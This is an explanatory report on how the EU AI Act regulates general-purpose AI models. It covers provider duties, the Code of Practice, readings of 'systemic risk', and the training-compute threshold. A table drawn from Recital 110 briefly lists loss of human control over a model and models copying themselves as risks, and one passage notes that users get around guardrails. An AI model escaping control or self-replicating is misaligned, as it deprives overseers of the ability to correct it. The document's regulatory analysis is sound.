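# How the EU AI Act defines and applies "systemic risk" for general-purpose AI models

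## The rules for general-purpose AI models: who must do what

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the EU's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, the last beginning in August 2028. Most of its provisions concern finished products, such as software that sorts job applications or the AI in a surgical robot. Chapter V covers the large general-purpose models on which many such products run. Every company that offers one of these models in the EU has a basic set of duties. Companies have heavier duties if their models may pose "systemic risk", which in the Act includes risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies.

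### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A model is the trained core of an AI product. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products. An AI system is the working product. Callaghan Innovation's *EU AI Policy Fact Sheet 5*, a guide from New Zealand's innovation agency, explains that adding components such as hardware, software and a user interface turns a model into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window and user accounts to OpenAI's general-purpose language models.

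The Act assigns duties by role, as the example of a recruitment tool illustrates. Suppose Mistral AI, a French developer, trains a language model and sells access to it. A software company builds a recruitment tool on the model by adding an upload page, instructions describing a good application and a screen that ranks the applicants. It sells the tool under its own brand to a supermarket chain, which uses it to shortlist applicants for cashier jobs.

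Mistral AI is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the EU market under its own name. A company that gives its model away for free is also a provider. The software company is a downstream provider because it offers an AI system that integrates a model. The supermarket chain is a deployer, the Act's word for whoever uses an AI system in a professional capacity. Someone who uses a chatbot at home for help with a cover letter is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act. The applicants whose letters are ranked have no duties under it either.

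The three companies' duties depend on their place in this chain. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, so the software company must meet the Act's strict product requirements, and the supermarket chain must follow rules on how it uses the tool. Mistral AI's duties concern the model, and it does not take on the high-risk requirements merely because a customer built a recruitment product. The supermarket chain has no duties regarding the model itself, as Callaghan Innovation points out.

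One company can hold two of these roles. OpenAI provides both its models and ChatGPT, and the definition of a downstream provider includes firms that integrate their own model. A developer that sells only the finished product must still follow the model rules. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own product and offers that product. A narrow exception covers models used for purely internal processes, but it does not apply to systemic-risk models. When one corporate group makes both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises both, with some exceptions. National authorities supervise most other systems.

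Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, which means they train it a little further on their own data. Under the European Commission's guidance, such a company becomes a model provider, with a provider's duties, only in exceptional cases. Even then, its duties cover only the modification, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' overview, *EU AI Act* (2025).

The AI Act applies to providers wherever they are based, so a Californian or Chinese developer that offers a model in the EU has the same duties as a French one. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model or system reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text of Article 2, which contains both rules.

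### How models entered a product-safety law

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. It followed EU product-safety law, in which the manufacturer states what a product is for and the rules depend on that intended purpose. The proposal therefore set out the risk levels that still form the bulk of the Act. From highest to lowest, these are a few banned practices, high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, uses subject to lighter transparency rules, and everything else.

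This pattern suits a CV sorter but fits a general-purpose model poorly, because a model that can draft poems, computer code and rejection letters has no single purpose from which a regulator could judge its risk. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made this problem hard for lawmakers to ignore. The Council, which represents the member states, wanted to extend the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems once the Commission had worked out how to apply them. The European Parliament preferred separate duties for what it called foundation models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy objected to imposing untested rules on such models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct.

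Chapter V still follows the compromise that Parliament, Council and Commission reached in closed negotiations. The duties are binding, but the Act states them in a few general sentences. The practical detail is in a voluntary code of practice.

### Two layers of duty

The first layer applies to every general-purpose model and consists mostly of paperwork, some of it useful to others. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a provider must:

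- keep technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content on which it trained the model.

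In the recruitment example, the second duty links Mistral AI to the software company. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. They lose this exemption if the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. In practice, classification depends mostly on training compute, because a model is presumed to have such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations developers count to measure training effort.

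The second layer, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, adds four duties to the first. The provider must evaluate the model to find and reduce systemic risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. It must also protect the model and the hardware that holds it against theft and attack. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) fits all of this on one page, which indicates how little detail the Act itself gives.

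These duties differ in scope. The duty to evaluate applies to a single model. The duty to assess and mitigate is wider because it includes risks that come from use, and most use takes place in other companies' products. Incident reporting also extends beyond the model, so a model provider has to learn about events in products it may never see. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

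### The Code of Practice and its legal effect

Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, about two months after the statutory deadline. The code contains 40 measures, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament. Two of the code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53 and address all providers. The third, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models.

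Kroet (2025), reporting for Euronews, reported 26 initial signatories to the code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 28 companies in April 2026, and by September 2026 the Commission's list had 21. Eight companies had left the list and one had joined. None of the eight was a prominent model developer, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI all remained. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

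Meta, the provider of the Llama models, is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. It argued that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe is on the wrong path, as Kroet reported. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also not on the list of signatories. The Act still binds any of these companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

Accounts of the Code differ on the legal effect of signing it. Some secondary sources describe this effect as a "presumption of conformity". In EU product law, that term means that a company following a recognised technical standard is treated as complying with the corresponding legal requirement until an authority shows otherwise. If signing the Code had this effect, the Commission would have to rebut the presumption before it could act against a signatory.

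Following the Code does not give providers a presumption of conformity. *Article 55(2)* reserves that presumption for European harmonised standards, which the EU's standardisation bodies draw up at the Commission's request, and no such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. Until one does, providers may rely on a code of practice to "demonstrate compliance", which is weaker than a presumption. The Code's own objectives, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirmed this in July 2026. Its recital 41 states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. A recital cannot create law, but this one is consistent with the operative text.

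The original Article 56 allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU by approving it through a formal implementing act. On 1 August 2025 the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, published their assessment that the Code was adequate. This was a separate step from approval by implementing act, although Latham & Watkins wrote in September 2025 that it had given the Code general validity. The Omnibus has since deleted the power to confer that status. Under *Article 56* as it now stands, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result, and providers may rely on a code that passes.

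A signatory therefore has an accepted way to argue that it complies, but the European Commission can still find that the company broke the law. The Commission says in its guidance that it will focus enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must report their own measures and explain why these suffice, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. This gives the Code some influence even over companies that rejected it. Meta, for example, refused to sign but may find that comparing its approach with the Code is the easiest way to justify it. Latham & Watkins notes that the AI Office may expect comparable standards from non-signatories, but that if it held them to the Code's exact requirements, the Code would no longer be voluntary.

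### When the duties apply

The duties of model providers began on 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office offered to treat signatories of the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet put every commitment into practice. That period ended on 2 August 2026, the date from which the European Commission enforces full compliance through fines, according to its questions and answers on the Code. The Omnibus did not change these dates but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems.

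| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Articles 53 and 55 apply to newly released general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements apply to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

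In the recruitment example, the company that trained the model has faced possible fines since August 2026, but the company that used it to build a tool for ranking applicants does not have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027. For those sixteen months, the Act relies more on its rules for models than its drafters intended, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, apply to the tool throughout.

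That makes it more important to know which harms providers can detect under the model rules. Article 55 applies to each provider separately, and its first requirement is that the provider evaluate its own model. This suits some harms. For example, a competent tester has a decent chance of finding out before release whether a model can help an amateur build a weapon. Other harms may not show up in such a test, because they appear only when thousands of employers rely on the same model or when products from several companies interact. The duty to assess risks at Union level seems broad enough to include these harms, at least on paper, but it is an open question whether the law will lead to more than tests of individual models.

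## How Article 3(65) defines systemic risk

Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", so the definition of that term decides which harms they have to look for. In the European Commission's text of Article 3, a systemic risk is a risk that meets all of these conditions:

- it is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models";
- it has "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
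- it can spread "at scale across the value chain".

Article 3 also defines "risk" as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed other parts of Article 3 but not these definitions, according to its text on EUR-Lex.

A model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the best general-purpose models available. The Act's definition names no particular ability, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, so assessing whether a model has high-impact capabilities requires comparing it with the most advanced models.

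In the recruitment example, the value chain runs from Mistral AI through the software company to the supermarket chain. A flaw in the model can pass into every product that uses it. This condition is easy to meet because the definition requires only that the risk *can* spread this way.

Under Article 3(65), a model's reach can satisfy the condition about the market, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. Under Recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya's *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the internal market due to its reach. The European Commission agrees with the recital in its questions and answers, where it writes that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks, for example through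 reach. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate such models. A very popular but unexceptional model could therefore be classified as having systemic risk even though the definition, read literally, covers only risks from capabilities it does not have.

### The examples in recital 110

Article 3(65) contains no examples of systemic risk, but Recital 110 has a long list that is expressly not exhaustive. Some of the examples are dangers that depend on what one model can do, and others are harms to society that build up across many uses. The recital does not separate the two kinds, although the difference matters for model testing.

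| Example in recital 110 | Kind | Where the harm would show |
|---|---|---|
| Easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | What one model can do | In the help the model gives a would-be attacker |
| Finding and exploiting weaknesses in software | What one model can do | In the attacks the model can carry out |
| Loss of human control over a model | What one model can do | In the model's behaviour when it acts on its own |
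| Models that copy themselves or train other models | What one model can do | In the model's behaviour when it acts on its own |
| Harmful bias and discrimination | Societal | In decisions about many people |
| Disinformation and harm to privacy that threaten democratic values | Societal | In public debate and elections |
| Spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content | Societal | In what large numbers of people see |
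| Interaction and tool use, such as control of physical systems | Both | In the model's skill and in the systems it can reach |
| A chain reaction that affects a whole city or field of activity | Both | In the links between the model and everything that depends on it |
| Major accidents and disruption of critical sectors | Both | In the outcome, whatever the cause |

The recital does not rank weapons above discrimination, but the European Commission's examples of systemic risk have narrowed. In December 2024, its questions and answers gave as examples weapons, loss of control and "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale". A version that followed the third draft of the Code of Practice cited the same recital but kept only weapons and loss of control. The final Code has a mandatory list of four risks, of which only harmful manipulation is clearly societal.

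### Three readings of "specific to"

Whether the societal examples count in law depends largely on the meaning of "specific to". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes three readings of the phrase.

The category reading, as it could be called, counts a risk as systemic only if the whole type of risk, such as cyber attacks, disinformation or bioterrorism, is specific to the most advanced models. Older models already contribute to all three, so this reading would exclude most of the risks listed in recital 110.

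On the marginal reading, a risk counts as systemic if the most advanced models make the harm significantly more probable or more severe than lesser models do. For example, an older model might be able to repeat what a textbook says about a toxin, while a newer one can also spot the mistakes in an amateur's procedure. The weapons risk counts because the newer model increases it. A risk to which both models contribute equally does not count, however high it is.

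The presence reading requires only that the risk come from capabilities the most advanced models have, even if many other models have them too. Writing text and generating images would both qualify.

Whether large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk depends on which reading is used. Suppose the recruitment tool ranks applicants lower when their names suggest a certain ethnic origin. On the category reading, this is not a systemic risk, since older models are biased too. On the presence reading, it can easily be one, because the bias comes from the ordinary ability to process text.

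On the marginal reading, the answer depends on whether more advanced models discriminate more. The research that Hacker and colleagues review is mixed. Larger models with further training on human or AI feedback can show less explicit bias. But implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations rather than in openly prejudiced statements, seems to grow with model size in the Llama and GPT families. One large comparison found that bias varied with the model and the context, and that size did not guarantee fairness.

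Hacker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that large-scale discrimination qualifies. They argue that companies use the most advanced models more widely and people trust them more, so a subtle bias does more damage. This argument is weaker than the one about weapons, because wide use is a matter of reach, and the most popular model is not always the most capable. A firm ranking thousands of cover letters, for example, may well choose a small, cheap model because the task is easy. However, under recital 110, systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, and capability is one reason people adopt and trust a model.

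Hallucinations, or false statements by chatbots, are harder still to fit into the marginal reading. Hacker and colleagues cite Chelli and colleagues (2024), who measured hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. A risk that falls as models improve is not specific to the best ones, unless their remaining errors are so convincing that people act on them more often. Hacker and colleagues see only a narrow chance that hallucinations could meet the definition in this way.

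They would prefer more open wording but conclude that the marginal reading prevails under the current text. It fits Article 3's definition of risk as a matter of degree and recital 110's statement that systemic risks grow with capabilities. The presence reading fits the rest of the Act badly. Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the ability to write text were enough. The Code also describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, with examples such as offensive cyber skills.

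Their remaining evidence is paragraphs 34 and 35 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which support only part of the conclusion. Under these paragraphs, a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold may argue that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk class because it lacks high-impact capabilities and therefore presents no systemic risk. The provider should submit evidence such as benchmark results.

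This is hard to reconcile with the presence reading. If writing text were a high-impact capability, every language model would have it, and no provider of one could win the argument. But neither paragraph mentions ordinary abilities such as text generation or compares the level of risk in older and newer models, so they do not help to choose between the category reading and the marginal reading. They also concern which models belong in the class, not which risks a provider must assess once its model is there.

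In a statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who chaired its drafting urged the European Commission to settle that matter by stating clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. Paragraphs 34 and 35 of the guidelines, which the Commission issued eight days later, contain no such statement. The guidelines are not binding in any case, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The marginal reading has the best support so far, but a court could still reject it.

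Under paragraph 40 of the guidelines, a provider cannot keep its model out of the class by pointing to its safety measures. The Commission considers that the risk is still there and that the provider must keep managing it. Hacker and colleagues argue, by contrast, that high-impact capabilities alone should not put a model in the class, because a model with near-perfect guardrails might pose no systemic risk. The Commission's position seems sensible, since users sometimes get around guardrails and a provider can weaken or remove them.

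### The "Union market" condition

A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, which is an odd condition for a law that aims to protect fundamental rights. Discrimination violates people's dignity and a false story about a politician can damage an election even when neither has an economic effect.

Interpreted narrowly, the condition refers to economic effects. The Act's history gives this reading some support, because the Act grew out of product-safety law and the EU adopted it largely under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. But Hacker and colleagues point out that the Digital Services Act has the same legal basis and contains no such condition.

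They favour a broad interpretation. They argue that law creates and regulates the Union market and that fundamental rights are among the rules that constitute it, so a serious threat to those rights is also a threat to the market. The definition gives this reading some support, because it refers to a market impact *due to* negative effects on rights or society. But they concede that the text still seems to require a market impact in addition to the harm.

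Recital 110 also supports the broad interpretation. It lists negative effects on democratic processes as a systemic risk in their own right, alongside effects on economic security. Under the narrow interpretation, a provider could disregard effects on democratic processes until someone showed their economic cost, even though the recital lists them as an example.

The dispute may matter less for discrimination than for damage to democratic debate. Biased software can lead employers to hire the wrong people by rejecting good applicants, or reduce a minority's access to capital by refusing its members loans. Hacker and colleagues count both as effects on the market. The economic cost of voters no longer trusting the news is much harder to establish, which would give a company an argument for leaving this risk out of its assessment.

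### A moving target

High-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better one. The European Commission writes in paragraph 38 of its guidelines that the term does not refer to a fixed level. In July 2025, the chairs of the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models in the EU. All three companies have since released more capable models.

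Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". If o3 could help someone plan an attack in 2025, it can give the same help for as long as people have access to it. But its capabilities no longer match those of the best models, so under the definition it can stop posing systemic risk even though neither the model nor its use has changed. Hacker and colleagues add that the definition becomes vague when progress slows, because many models then have similar abilities and it is unclear which are the "most advanced".

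In practice, a model does not automatically leave the systemic-risk class when a rival overtakes it. The compute threshold for the presumption stays the same until the Commission amends it. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification. The shifting standard therefore matters most for new models. A developer that notified the Commission today of a model with o3's abilities would have a better chance of keeping it out of the class than OpenAI had in 2025.

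The case for letting the standard move is stronger for some risks than for others. The European Commission writes that the class may change to reflect "potential societal adaptation to increasingly advanced models". For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is less dangerous once companies have repaired the flaws it can find. An old model also adds little danger if anyone can use a stronger one. But people remain just as vulnerable to a toxin after a stronger model is released, and a biased model that stays in use continues to harm the people it ranks.

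### Systemic risk in finance

"Systemic risk" has an older meaning in financial law. Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010, which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the stability of the EU's financial system, originally defined it as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Kaufman and Scott's definition, among the most cited, contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its individual parts.

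A bank run shows how systemic risk in finance differs from the AI Act's definition. One bank fails, customers of other banks panic and withdraw their money, and sound banks fail too. A regulator who examined each bank separately could miss this danger because it comes from the connections between them. The Act instead starts with the capabilities of individual models and requires that the risk can spread along the value chain, from a model to the products that use it. Financial regulators worry just as much about failures that spread between companies at the same level.

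The AI Act is not alone in using the term more widely. In 2003 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development applied it to health, transport, telecommunications and the environment. What the financial comparison brings out is how little the Act's definition has to do with connections. Hacker and colleagues try to restore them in a framework with four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

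- **Single model.** Many companies rely on one model, and its failures reach all of them. A biased language model might distort hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- **Several models.** Different models fail in the same way or at the same time. Financial firms whose models learned from similar data might all sell during a crisis and deepen it.
- **Model and platform.** A large platform amplifies what a model does. Social media algorithms that maximise users' attention may, for example, create echo chambers.
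- **Model and institution.** A public authority or a bank builds AI into important decisions. If predictive policing software learns from biased records, it can send officers back to the same neighbourhoods and entrench the bias.

The criteria at each level are the scale of the harm, whether it is worse for society than the sum of the individual injuries, whether it is reversible, and whether it can cascade unpredictably. None of these criteria depends on how advanced a model is.

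Article 3(65) fits the single-model level better than the others, provided that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. When several trading models sell at the same moment, for example, the danger comes from their similarity, which is not a capability of any one model and can arise even among mediocre models. The definition refers to "models" in the plural, which leaves some room to argue that it covers such combinations, but Article 55 places duties on each provider for its own model.

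### Uncertainty as part of the law

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025), a legal scholar at Stockholm University, raises the more basic objection that lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models would cause and made "systemic risk" a legal category that stands in for this uncertainty without resolving it. A company that wants to know what it must prevent learns only that systemic risks come from high-impact capabilities, which are whatever the best models can do. Carey calls this definition recursive. Because the standard comes from existing models and changes with them, it also gives developers little guidance about models they are still planning.

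Carey argues that the Act leaves much of the decision about what "systemic risk" covers to private actors. Model developers helped draft the Code, along with hundreds of other organisations, and developers carry out the risk assessments themselves. He expects them to favour risks they can measure by technical means, and he points to the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights into a list for "potential consideration".

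The point about drafting is easy to overstate, because independent experts wrote the Code and following it does not settle whether a company complies with the Act. Carey's concern about measurement is more persuasive. Providers can test whether a model writes working attack code, but they have no comparable test for whether it erodes trust in elections. Even companies that act in good faith are therefore likely to give more attention to cyberattacks.

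Defenders of an open term can reply that a fixed list would date quickly. The Act's history supports them, since ChatGPT exposed the gap in the 2021 proposal within two years. Carey himself writes that lawmakers' commitment to a rigid framework made it harder for them to respond. He also describes how EU fishing rules regulated the mesh size of nets so that small fish could escape, but scientists later began to question whether it was wise to catch the large ones instead. He uses the example to show how law can build on science that later changes, but it also illustrates the danger of writing too precise a rule too early. He does not want to leave general-purpose AI unregulated, and he accepts that the alternatives have their own risks.

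However, an open term needs an authority to keep it up to date. The Commission can revise its guidelines, and the Court of Justice can correct them. Until either institution settles what "specific to" means, the flexibility mainly benefits the companies that make the first assessment.

Another defence of the restriction to the most advanced models is that lawmakers may choose whom to burden. The chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. Hacker and colleagues agree that such a limit can be legitimate. It spares small companies, sets a clear line and lets regulators concentrate on the most likely sources of harm. Their objection is that the Act presents this policy choice as a fact about risk, as if only the most advanced models could cause systemic harm. Image models well behind the frontier have already produced large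 numbers of fake nude pictures. Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk broadly and state separately which providers have duties.

This change would leave the duties with the same few companies, but they would have to assess discrimination and false information even if their models were no worse than older ones. The best argument against it is that a developer can do little about a risk that every other model poses too. That is a good argument when the risk is deliberate misuse, because a fraudster can turn to another model if one refuses. It is much weaker when the risk is bias. Job applicants do not choose the model that ranks them, and if its developer corrects the bias, they benefit even if every rival model stays the same.

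## The training-compute threshold and a biology model that falls below it

Finding out whether a model matches the most advanced ones requires testing it against them, and a company and a regulator could argue about the results for months. Article 51 avoids most of that work by using the amount of computation used to train the model, which a provider can estimate with simple arithmetic before training begins. However, this amount doesn't measure what the model can do or how many people it affects.

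### From training run to classification

A general-purpose AI model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't have to prove them. The European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated in July 2026, still uses this original threshold.

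A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP also counts as having systemic risk if benchmarks and other technical tools show that it has high-impact capabilities. But Article 51 names no benchmark or passing score, so a provider whose model stays below the compute threshold has little reason to classify it as having systemic risk.

Under Article 52, if Mistral AI planned a model that needed 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that the model would cross it. It could contest the classification in its notification, but the model would remain classified as having systemic risk if the Commission found the argument poorly substantiated. If Mistral AI didn't notify the Commission, the Commission could still designate the model if it learned of it. The Commission must also publish and update a list of models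 with systemic risk.

If the model needs only 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission can still designate it, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which range from the number of parameters to the number of users. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, the decision rests on an overall assessment, so a model need not meet every criterion. Mistral AI could ask the Commission to reconsider no sooner than six months after designation, and only for new reasons.

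The Commission can also change the threshold. Article 51 requires it to do so when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have become more efficient. The change would not need new legislation, because the Commission would use a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, recommended regular reviews of the threshold. Their study is one of six by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

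### How to estimate training compute

Most of the calculation in training depends on two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which it learns. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

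Two of Meta's Llama models fall on different sides of the line. Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The first model is at 63% of the threshold and the second is at almost four times the threshold.

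When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, it comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold, although it has far more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B.

Erben and colleagues also describe a second method, in which the provider multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they actually reached. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports examples of both methods from the Commission's guidelines. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula above. Another model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which the guidelines convert into 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.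 That implies about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly half its advertised maximum.

Under recital 111, the count includes all computation meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training on large amounts of text, generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers, therefore counts. Safety tests don't count because they don't improve the model. The computation a finished model uses to answer its users doesn't count either. Under the guidelines, providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. An error of that size would not move either Llama model across the threshold.

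### Why regulators count compute

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes the general case for this measure. Training compute tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks. It is available early in a model's life, regulators can compare it across companies, and outsiders can verify it. The paper concludes that no better measure currently exists for finding the models that deserve further scrutiny.

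Early timing is perhaps the most important of these advantages. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then the company has spent its money and a thief could steal the model. Erben and colleagues propose that providers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. A company planning a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B knows at that point that it will exceed the threshold.

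*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, also supports using compute as an "imperfect quantitative proxy indicator for now". It prefers compute to the amount of training data because data quality matters more than volume. It asks for an additional option based on capabilities, but concedes that benchmarks change too often to provide legal certainty.

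A regulator that can demand a company's records can check its compute figures, but researchers who rely on press releases and guesses about data centres evidently cannot do so reliably. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. As a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, McCandlish is in a position to know the actual figures.

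### How the measure loses touch with capability

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year as developers find more efficient methods. At that rate, a capability level that requires 10^25 FLOP today will require about 1.7 × 10^24 next year and 2.8 × 10^23 the year after. New models would then fall below a fixed threshold despite being as capable as earlier models that exceeded it.

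This has a limited effect if the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, as the Act's definition suggests, because a capability that now takes little compute to achieve is usually no longer the most advanced. It matters more if the threshold is meant to catch dangerous models, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous if it took little compute to train.

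At the same time, older models accumulate in the class, and the total can only grow because a model's training compute never falls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models, had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025.

It is unclear how close the leading models are to falling below the threshold. According to 机器之心, McCandlish also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. That figure is ten times the EU threshold, so his statement doesn't place any Claude model below it. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have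 used more than 10^26. If a leading model ever does need less than 10^25 FLOP, the presumption won't cover it, even though it was written for such models.

Reinforcement learning makes the measure less reliable in another way. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, discusses pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text and does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, reproduces figures for several models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a general capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Most of these differences must come from what happened after pre-training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found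 that the best scores on its own index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason before they answer.

The EU's count includes reinforcement learning, so it partly reflects this progress. But if reinforcement learning adds more capability per FLOP than pre-training, two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in capability. The figures for Claude and GPT fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they don't break down compute by training stage.

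The count excludes computation after release. A model may solve problems when it reasons for an hour that it cannot solve when it answers at once, but its training compute is the same in both cases. In its questions and answers, the European Commission accepts that models below the threshold may pose systemic risk through "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, also produces more capability from less training. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists it among the developments that undermine the threshold. The compute used to generate the answers counts as synthetic data generation, but recital 111 does not list the large model's original training among its examples of what counts.

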